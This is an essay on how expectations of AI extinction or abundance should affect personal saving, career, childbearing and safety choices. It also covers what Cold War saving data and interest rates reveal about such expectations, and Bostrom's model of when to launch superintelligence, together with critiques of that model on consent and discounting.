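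For a student, the chance that AI takes over the work may matter more than the chance of dying. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that the journalist Jasmine Sun asked many AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and nearly all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left.

Mowshowitz gave more definite advice in early 2023, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He would take AI into account when choosing a new career but wouldn't leave a job because of it, since earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had turned out wrong. He also recommended learning to code, but that was before coding agents, and programming looks like a riskier choice now. His more general advice to stay flexible has held up better. *Eleven Practical Ways* recommends improving people skills, on the grounds that the last jobs left will be those in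 which customers want a human being. This seems sensible partly because people skills are also useful if AI progress stalls.

Krueger made a larger change by devoting his working life to reducing the danger, and he says he gave up huge financial incentives to do so. The saving model can't be used to judge that decision, because it includes only what he spends on himself.

### Children

Krueger also chose not to have children. With a 50 percent risk over ten years, a child born today has a 50 percent chance of reaching 18 if the danger ends after that, and a 29 percent chance if the risk continues at the same rate. Under Gleave's estimate, the chance is at least 85 percent.

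People who agree on the odds of survival can still disagree about whether to have children, because they disagree about whether a short life is better than none. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and few people now think that parents were wrong to have children then, though those parents had much less choice. Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should still have them. He writes that he "would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all", and that children make their parents' lives better even if the world then ends. He makes an exception only for a very few people whose work on the problem is hard to replace. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling them often that they may not grow up.

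His argument is strongest if the child would live happily and die suddenly. It is weaker for someone who expects a slow collapse, with years of hunger or violence first. A prospective parent's decision therefore also depends on how a catastrophe would happen, which a P(doom) doesn't measure.

*Eleven Practical Ways* gives a more hopeful reason for waiting to have children. It predicts that fertility medicine will improve so much in the 2030s that having a child in one's forties will be about as routine as it now is for women in their thirties, so nobody should settle for the wrong partner out of hurry. If that improvement comes ten years later than predicted, a woman who follows this advice may permanently lose the chance to have a child. The advice is reasonable for someone who isn't sure she wants children yet, but it's a poor reason to delay if she already has a partner and wants a child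 now.

### Health and physical risks

Even a small chance of a vastly longer life should give a person more reason to be careful, though someone who expects to die in a Singularity might think they have less.

*How much should we value life?*, an essay on LessWrong, starts with a typical value of $10 million for a life with 50 years left, which makes the risk of dying in a car cost a driver about $250 a year. The essay then supposes a 10 percent chance of living 100,000 years after a Singularity, or 10,000 expected years, and raises that yearly cost to about $25,000. (Scaling by years would give $50,000, since 10,000 is 200 times 50.) It concludes that driving is probably not worth it, but that paying to have one's body frozen after death is. Bostrom has applied similar reasoning to the risks that a whole society should take.

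The calculation assumes that 100,000 years are 2,000 times as good as 50. Most people wouldn't give up a guaranteed 50 years for a 1 in 1,000 chance of living 100,000 years, although this trade would double their expected lifespan. And someone who earns $60,000 a year can't spend $25,000 on avoiding each small danger. So the exact figure isn't a useful guide to how much anyone should pay.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose a 35-year-old would otherwise live another 45 years but has a 50 percent chance of dying in an extinction event within the next ten. If such deaths come after five years on average, the person can expect 25 more years, so a fatal accident would take away 25 expected years instead of 45. If the person also has a 10 percent chance of living another 1,000 years, and a 40 percent chance of an ordinary lifespan, the expectation rises to about 120 years.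 Even a 2 percent chance of the thousand years would bring it back to about 45. A person can therefore think extinction is as likely as survival and still have good reason to wear a seat belt, as long as they also see some chance of the long life that Kurzweil hoped for.

*Eleven Practical Ways* applies this to motorcycles, arguing that a young rider may be risking several times as many years as they think. It notes that accidents, suicide and homicide cause about 58 percent of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44, and advises against drunk driving, hard drugs and violent company. Slower dangers such as smoking may matter less, because if medicine improves quickly, doctors may be able to repair the damage before it kills someone who is now 25. The post still advises against smoking because it also does harm sooner. For similar reasons, it advises many patients with incurable conditions to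 avoid risky treatments now and concentrate on staying alive until better ones exist. That advice is harder to follow for someone who is in severe pain or doubts that the cure will come in time.

### Plans that also work if the world goes on

Mowshowitz's advice on nearly all these questions comes from the principle that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is likely soon. A normal future could still happen, and being unprepared for it would be stressful long before it arrived and would hurt the people who depend on you. He also says that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, but soon feels empty. He would do some enjoyable things sooner, such as the first few items on a bucket list, and keep the rest of the plan.

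Mowshowitz compares the fear of AI with the fear of nuclear war. He says that RAND Corporation employees who planned nuclear strategy during the Cold War paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given how close war came. But the war didn't happen, and those who reached retirement had to manage without those savings.

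The principle matters most for choices that are hard to reverse.

| Choice | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|
| Paying into a US retirement account | Fairly easy. Early withdrawal usually costs a 10 percent penalty plus tax |
| Not paying in | Possible, but expensive after many years |
| Buying a house with a mortgage | Possible, though selling takes time and the owner is tied to one place |
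| Borrowing money to spend now | Hard. The lender still wants it back |
| Leaving a job or postponing a degree | Often possible, depending on the field and the person's age |
| Postponing children | Easy at first, impossible later |
| Having a child | Impossible |
| Taking a risk that turns out to be fatal | Impossible |

Retirement accounts are less of a commitment than they sound. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that savers with a Roth 401(k), a common American retirement account, can often withdraw their own contributions early without paying tax. Mowshowitz adds that after a few years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty for early withdrawal. So someone who saves and later becomes convinced that the end is near can still spend most of the money.

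A person who doesn't save and then changes their mind has a bigger problem. If they planned to save for thirty years at a return of 5 percent after inflation but skipped the first ten, they would have to save twice as much in each of the remaining twenty years to end up with the same amount.

Debt is even worse. Mowshowitz imagines someone who borrows money due in 2033 because they expect the world to have ended by then. To be able to repay it if the world is still there, they have to set aside enough money, so they can't really spend the loan. Otherwise, they face ruin if they survive. He makes an exception for a mortgage, which in the United States has a low rate and a tax advantage, and can be paid off by selling the house.

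## Whether fear of catastrophe changes saving and interest rates

Six researchers can't show how a whole population saves when it expects a catastrophe. The Cold War offers a better test, because many people thought a nuclear war was likely and would kill them. If such fear makes people save less, saving rates should fall when it rises. Some economists also argue that if investors expected AI to bring either extinction or great abundance, long-term interest rates would already be much higher.

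### Saving during the Cold War

The economist Joel Slemrod was the first to look for the effect. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he compared American saving from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints to show how close its editors think the world is to nuclear war. In those years the clock ranged from two to twelve minutes to midnight, and it was closest after both superpowers had developed hydrogen bombs. Households and firms together saved 10.2 percent of their income on average. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod estimated that moving the clock from twelve minutes to two lowered this rate by 1.7 percentage points.

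The 1970s were safer than the 1950s by the Doomsday Clock, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod suggested that this was because a war would have killed more people by then, and he built a second measure that combined the clock with the size of the Soviet arsenal. On this measure, moving the clock from nine minutes before midnight to four, as the editors did between 1979 and 1981, would lower saving by 3.9 points. The second measure fits the data better, but it rises steeply between 1948 and 1979, so many other things that changed over those years could produce a similar fit.

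Household saving is very unlikely to have influenced the clock, so reverse causation isn't much of a worry here. The bigger problem is that the editors moved the hands only eight times in those 32 years, which leaves few changes to learn from. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found a large effect, but did not regard the tests as conclusive.

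Comparing countries avoids relying on one country's history. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used Gallup polls from 20 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984 to find the share of people who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. In the United States that share was 54.5 percent and the private saving rate was 9.6 percent. In Japan the figures were 38 and 19.3 percent. After allowing for income growth, the age of the population, pensions and how many older men worked, a share ten points higher was associated with a saving rate 4.1 points lower. That would account for about 6.8 points of the 9.7-point difference in saving rates between the two countries.

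Twenty countries are very few for an estimate that controls for five other influences. Slemrod also gave larger countries more weight. When he counted every country equally, the estimated effect fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2, so the true effect could easily be zero. He mentions an earlier study by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey that found no consistent relationship between national saving and fear of war in several advanced countries.

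The 4.1-point figure is also too large to take literally. The average saving rate in the sample was about 15 percent. If ten more people in every hundred came to think war likely and stopped saving altogether, that rate would fall by only 1.5 points. Everyone else might have become more worried too, but they would have had to cut their saving a lot to make up the difference.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992) reports that the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war at 50 percent or more fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. If the estimate from the 20 countries were right, this drop should have added more than nine points to private saving, roughly doubling it. But Americans saved less at the end of the decade than at the start. Other things changed in the 1980s, so this doesn't prove that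 fear had no effect, but it is strong evidence against an effect that large.

Russett and Slemrod's own evidence came from telephone surveys of individuals in April and October 1990. Those who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and planned to save less compared with what they were already saving. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. But a survey of this kind can't rule out that some unmeasured factor, such as general gloominess or a run of bad luck, made people both fearful and short of money.

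### Expecting an early death, or a lost job

Better evidence comes from people who expect to die early for individual reasons, such as illness, because some of it comes close to an experiment. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) collect several such studies in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected them. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

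Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found the same pattern in a survey of Americans. Respondents more pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after the researchers controlled for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social background. Unlike the Malawian studies, this one shows only a correlation. People who are pessimistic about survival may also be pessimistic about wages or share prices, and Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) point out in *Correlated Beliefs* that nobody had systematically measured how such beliefs are correlated.

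(Chow and colleagues also review the Cold War studies, but they give the American results the wrong way round, as if fear of war had raised saving.)

People seem to save less when they have good reason to expect a shorter life. Expecting extinction might reduce saving more than expecting to die early from an illness, because someone who expects only their own death can still save for their children. But the effect might also be weaker, because a genetic test is much more convincing than a forecast about AI.

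Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks the same people about both extinction from AI and their saving. The closest is the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), in which workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less over the coming year. Cooper, Chapleau and Hagler had expected these workers to save more as a precaution. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* adds that trouble affording things in 2025 strengthened the effect of job fears on expected saving.

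This result should make us more cautious about the nuclear surveys. Fear of losing wages gives people a reason to save more, as the saving model in the previous section implied, so a shorter horizon can't explain why the worried workers expected to save less. More likely, many of them were already struggling. Some people who feared nuclear war in 1990 may have been struggling too.

### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

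Chow and colleagues look for expectations about AI in interest rates rather than in surveys. In the saving model, extinction and abundance both made a saved dollar almost worthless to its owner, so if investors expect either one, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to persuade them to lend.

The argument uses the real interest rate r, which is the yearly rate after inflation. The lowest rate at which people will lend depends on four quantities:

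- **ρ** is impatience, the extra return people want each year just for waiting.
- **h** is the hazard rate, here the yearly probability of extinction.
- **g** is the yearly growth in what each person spends.
- **γ** is relative risk aversion, as in the saving model.

Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year. They get back 1 + r dollars, but only with probability 1 − h is anyone there to spend them. Because people will be richer by then, each dollar will be worth only (1 + g)^(−γ) times as much as it is now, and impatience reduces its value further by a factor of 1 + ρ. Lending is just worthwhile when

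(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ) = 1

For small rates, this is very close to

r = ρ + h + γg

With ρ at 1 percent, g at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, r is 2 percent. Either a yearly extinction risk of 3 percent or an increase in growth from 1 to 4 percent would raise r to 5 percent. If people were sure that AI would make spending grow by 30 percent a year, r would be about 31 percent, far above the rates rich countries are used to.

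In *AGI and the EMH*, the forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that the low interest rates of the time showed markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They thought low rates on loans of 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or that markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise.

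This argument is persuasive against near-certainty, but much less so against moderate probabilities. A 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect lowers the value of a bond by about 10 percent, whether it lasts ten years or thirty. A thirty-year bond spreads that loss over three times as many years, so its yearly rate has to rise by only a third as much. The following table uses the formula for a transition risk that people face only in the next ten years.

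| Chance of extinction in the next ten years, with no danger afterwards | Rise in the ten-year real rate | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

An equal chance of abundance would raise interest rates by the same amount, as long as a dollar would then be almost worthless to its owner. If every investor agreed with Nate Soares that extinction within ten years is more likely than not, the rise would be obvious. If they all accepted Evan Hubinger's 10 percent instead, the thirty-year rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which it often does for ordinary reasons.

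### Testing the argument

The link between growth and interest rates is the easier part of the formula to test. Chow and colleagues compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in professional forecasts of growth. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and survey forecasts of inflation in a larger group of countries. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. That is a smaller effect than in the example above, but rates would still rise enormously if people expected growth of 30 percent. However, changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and Chow and colleagues accept that much else affected them.

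They have no comparable test for extinction, because no country's investors have ever expected it much more than another's. They rely instead on the studies of illness and nuclear war, which concern how much people save. Even if people do save less, interest rates may not rise by as much as the formula suggests. People who save less spend more today, so their spending grows more slowly over the next few years. For a while, this lower g offsets part of the higher h.

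*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields (the yearly return to someone who buys a bond at its current price) should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

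To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured yields around those. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, yields fell more than chance would easily explain, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With a window of 30 days, the pooled result was no longer significant after this correction.

They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that were followed by earlier predictions. That makes a coincidence less likely, though dropping two or three well-chosen dates can remove the statistical significance. One of the 30 dates, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, was four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

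Taken at face value, the fall means that AI progress makes investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world without scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi read it roughly this way in the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*. But if the whole fall came from the chance of an extreme outcome, each release would have lowered the yearly probability of one by 0.098 percentage points, and thirty releases would have lowered it by 2.9 points. Investors would then have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9 percent a year, or about 26 percent a decade. It would be strange for them to have lost nearly all of that fear or hope while AI was improving faster than most forecasters had predicted.

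Andrews and Farboodi found another reason to doubt that extreme outcomes fully explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should move both prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, however, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

The paper now discusses several other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while those who mainly buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. It may enrich households that save most of any extra income and so buy more bonds. Or investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default didn't clearly change around the releases.

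Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca's 2025 model, competition for wealth before AI takes over people's jobs raises one-year rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. In a 2026 model that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Maresca shows how the same technology could lower rates. Federal Reserve officials also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, quote Governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise real rates by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

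Real rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the American natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day periods around major AI releases, they found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, which counts against reading the rise as a sign that investors are beginning to expect AI to kill everyone. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.

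### Why investors might not show what they believe

Some people may not have thought about AI risk. If most households pay no attention to it but bond traders do, the traders can still move rates, as Chow and colleagues point out. If the traders don't believe in it either, low rates are evidence only of their disbelief, and traders have no special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do.

Traders who expect human extinction have little to gain from betting on it. Investors who are right when the market is wrong usually profit once events prove them right, but in this case the event that proved them right would also kill them. A fund that bets on rising interest rates benefits its clients only if other investors begin to fear extinction early enough for the clients to spend the money.

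Mowshowitz objects that people who borrow to spend now still have to repay the loan if they survive. Someone who borrows $100,000 for thirty years at a real rate of 2 percent will owe about $181,000 in today's money. If they think there is an even chance that nobody will be alive to collect it, they expect to repay about $91,000, which is less than they borrowed. But few people would take that risk, and few banks would lend on those terms without security. So even a trader convinced of doom will probably not bet much money on it, and a few traders can't outweigh everyone else in such a large market.

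Other fears lower interest rates instead of raising them. For example, a person who thinks AI may take their job without killing them has a reason to buy safe bonds. The formula leaves out this kind of uncertainty, and a fear of poverty could hide a fear of extinction if their effects on rates were about the same size.

Expecting abundance may not raise interest rates by as much as the formula implies either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI keeps inventing new things that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich they become, and growth would then give them no reason to save less. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone has no effect on saving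 either. Neither exception applies to extinction, so low rates are better evidence against a widespread expectation of extinction than against one of abundance.

### What interest rates reveal

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The simplest explanation is that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who don't expect that growth soon, or at all.

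The one-point rise in the natural rate since 2020 gives a rough upper limit on how likely investors think extinction or abundance is. If those expectations caused the whole rise, the formula gives a combined probability of about 1 percent a year, or 26 percent over thirty years. The studies of AI releases suggest that they caused none of it, though hidden fears of poverty could make the true figure somewhat higher. Still, investors as a group are clearly not behaving as if a Singularity were nearly certain to kill everyone or make everyone rich within a few decades.

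This limits what they can believe about p and s together, but it places almost no limit on s alone. Share prices don't reliably separate hope from fear either. Extinction would make shares worthless and abundance might make them valuable, but faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, so Chow and colleagues conclude that its effect on share prices could go either way. Bonds can't distinguish the two at all, because interest rates would be much the same whether everyone expected to die in a Singularity in 2040 or to become unimaginably rich that year.

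## How much risk a society should accept for a Singularity

People can't choose individually whether to go through a Singularity, as they can choose how much to save. If a company builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, the people who wanted to wait will die too. Whoever allows or forbids the attempt is therefore deciding for eight billion people whether to take that risk. A low probability of surviving a Singularity is a reason to forbid the attempt, but how strong a reason depends on what people would gain if they survived and what will happen to them without a Singularity.

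Nick Bostrom, who has done as much as almost anyone to warn about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that even a high risk of it may be worth taking. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

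His calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of the generations that might have followed doesn't make it worse.

### How life expectancy can rise while nearly everyone dies

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, only about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching the superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

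(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is. Let m0 be the yearly probability of dying without superintelligence, and m1 the same probability after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

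In the example, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1400. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two lifespans and three levels of quality.

| Years of life after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it can't stop ageing. Even then, the limit is well above most risk estimates in the surveys of researchers.

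But launching can raise life expectancy even when it will probably kill everyone. At a risk of 97 percent, it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42, which is the average of a 97 percent chance of dying immediately and a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years. A healthy 30-year-old who would otherwise almost certainly live through the next month would almost certainly die, along with everyone they know.

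Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A LessWrong reader pointed out that, by this measure, a 97 percent risk of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second option horrifying. The reader added that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the second leaves 240 million people who could have descendants.

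Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to say his simple model makes a 97 percent risk acceptable, since the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. This distinction is reasonable, but a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone would be doing more than allowing progress.

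Another reader asked why everyone should expect to get the longer life. Suppose that after a successful launch one person in a hundred lives for 1,400 years and the rest live for 40, as they would have without it. The average is then about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 25 percent. If people already know who will get the longer life, the other 99 percent have no reason to accept any risk.

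The 97 percent limit also depends on people valuing the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, so that a year of life counts for 3 percent less with each year they have to wait for it, the limit drops to 44 percent. The drop is this large because the later centuries then count for almost nothing.

People may also care less about each extra year as their lives get longer. Bostrom represents this with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 for years of life, a figure he derives from health economics. At that level, 1,400 years is about 14 times as valuable as 40, instead of 35 times. If both lifespans were certain, the limit would be 93 percent. With a risk aversion of 0.9, 1,400 years would be only 1.4 times as valuable as 40, and the limit would be 30 percent. Nobody has had to choose between lives of 40 and 1,400 years, so it's hard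 to know whether preferences about ordinary lifespans are a good guide.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

A society doesn't have to choose between launching now and never launching. A patient may postpone an operation until surgeons improve, although the disease could kill them first. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If it makes 10 percent progress a year, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Meanwhile, people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

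(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate (10 percent a year corresponds to an r of 0.105). At that point, another year's research would save no more years of life than the year's ordinary deaths would cost.

The next table gives some of Bostrom's results. Each column adds an assumption to those of the columns before it. With all the assumptions included, the last column gives the risk of killing everyone that still remains at launch.

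| Starting risk, yearly safety progress | Counting years of life only | Discounting by 3% a year | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years count for less | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 5.0% |
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
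| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 95%, 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 21.6% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it makes the long life after a launch worth less. A better life after the launch shortens the wait because people are eager to reach it. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

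The risks at launch are alarming. In the third row, the best policy under the model is to wait four years and then launch a system with nearly an even chance of killing everyone. The recommended wait also varies widely between columns, from none when only years of life count to 29 years with discounting.

Bostrom probably overstates the harm of waiting. He assumes that everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 percent of eight billion. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now, and by then research could have made a launch much safer.

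This makes a big difference to short delays. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the recommended wait in the model's first column is eight months. If the death rate among people now alive starts at 0.8 percent and rises to about 0.9 percent over the next decade as they age, the same formula gives a wait of roughly ten years. So even someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive may have good reason to wait much longer than the time given in the table.

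A medical breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer still. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. A fifty-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. Some LessWrong readers thought he should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, instead of treating it as a special case. Others pointed out that freezing the bodies of people who die might let a later superintelligence revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or freezing would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and hardly anyone has chosen to be frozen.

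### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause before putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after they become able to build it, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the rate is 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent for the following year, which together cut the risk nearly in half in about sixteen months. After that, progress slows again. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause lasts nine months, and with 50 percent it lasts 1.3 years. If developers could also skip the five-year wait, the best choice in the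 model would be to skip it in both cases and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom assumed the rates of progress rather than measuring them. Studying a finished system should teach researchers more than studying its weaker predecessors, but it would also be more dangerous. The pause would have to happen while several companies were close to having the most valuable technology ever made. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it might be overtaken if it paused for 1.3 years.

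He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date. But a single pass isn't very informative. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10 or 20 percent, passing one test only lowers the chance that it is the more dangerous kind from 50 to 47 percent.

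### Who gains from an early launch

The best time to launch differs from person to person. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old. People who are already that healthy would not live longer on average if the launch came this year instead of next. Unless it would also make their lives much better, they should want to wait for as long as waiting makes the launch safer. But if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a patient with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would live longer on average with an immediate launch at any risk below about 48 percent.

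Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain than people who enjoy their lives. Bostrom argues that a society should therefore launch earlier if it gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethical theories recommend. His argument assumes that the benefits would reach those people.

Some people think that nobody needs much more than seventy years of life, which would weaken the case for launching superintelligence early. Bostrom suspects that they are thinking of illness and loneliness in old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people value their remaining time more than others might assume, but it doesn't show that they want to live for another thousand years. Several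 LessWrong readers doubted that most people want radical life extension at all.

Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He doubts they would accept even 1 percent, let alone 20 or 95 percent, and expects them to think the question was crazy. Their reaction wouldn't prove that they had weighed the choice correctly, since people often answer strange questions badly. But overruling them for their own good is paternalistic, and Häggström doesn't want that kind of paternalism when it carries a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

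### Consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon may recommend a dangerous operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. With superintelligence, a few companies and governments might decide for everyone, including people who would rather keep the life they have.

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks goes a bit too far. He instead asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

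One could reply that waiting also harms people without their consent. Someone who will die of cancer next year might want the launch now, and the majority who outvote that person will probably live to see a later one. However, a patient who dies during a delay dies of a disease they would have had anyway, whereas someone who dies in a failed launch is killed by other people's actions. Bostrom himself used this kind of distinction when he replied that killing people by lottery might differ from allowing technology to progress. If the distinction matters there, it also supports Häggström's demand for consent.

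A vote wouldn't fully settle the question, because children and people not yet born would have no say. It would also be hard to give billions of people a fair account of a risk that experts put anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent. Häggström's standard is therefore easier to use for objecting to a secret or hurried launch than for approving a launch.

### What the calculation leaves out

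Bostrom previously argued that extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Häggström finds it irresponsible to publish the person-affecting calculation while postponing the one that counts those lives. He fears that policymakers will treat the result as advice, and that Bostrom will be able to say he was only working out what one view implies.

The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for discussion opens with a note that a full answer would need to consider other important factors, and that he might never write the planned analysis of humanity's long-term interests. He also sets aside aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives.

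When LessWrong readers complained about the person-affecting view, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that it is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts one at a time. He added that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on amenities for the present population than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste.

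One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive benefits. This seems right. Most people make few sacrifices for people in the twenty-third century, but they would still be upset to learn that humanity won't survive until then. Many also want their children to have children, and some want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks that concern for one's children, which favours a later launch, and concern for one's parents, which favours an earlier one, roughly cancel out. But no opposing concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

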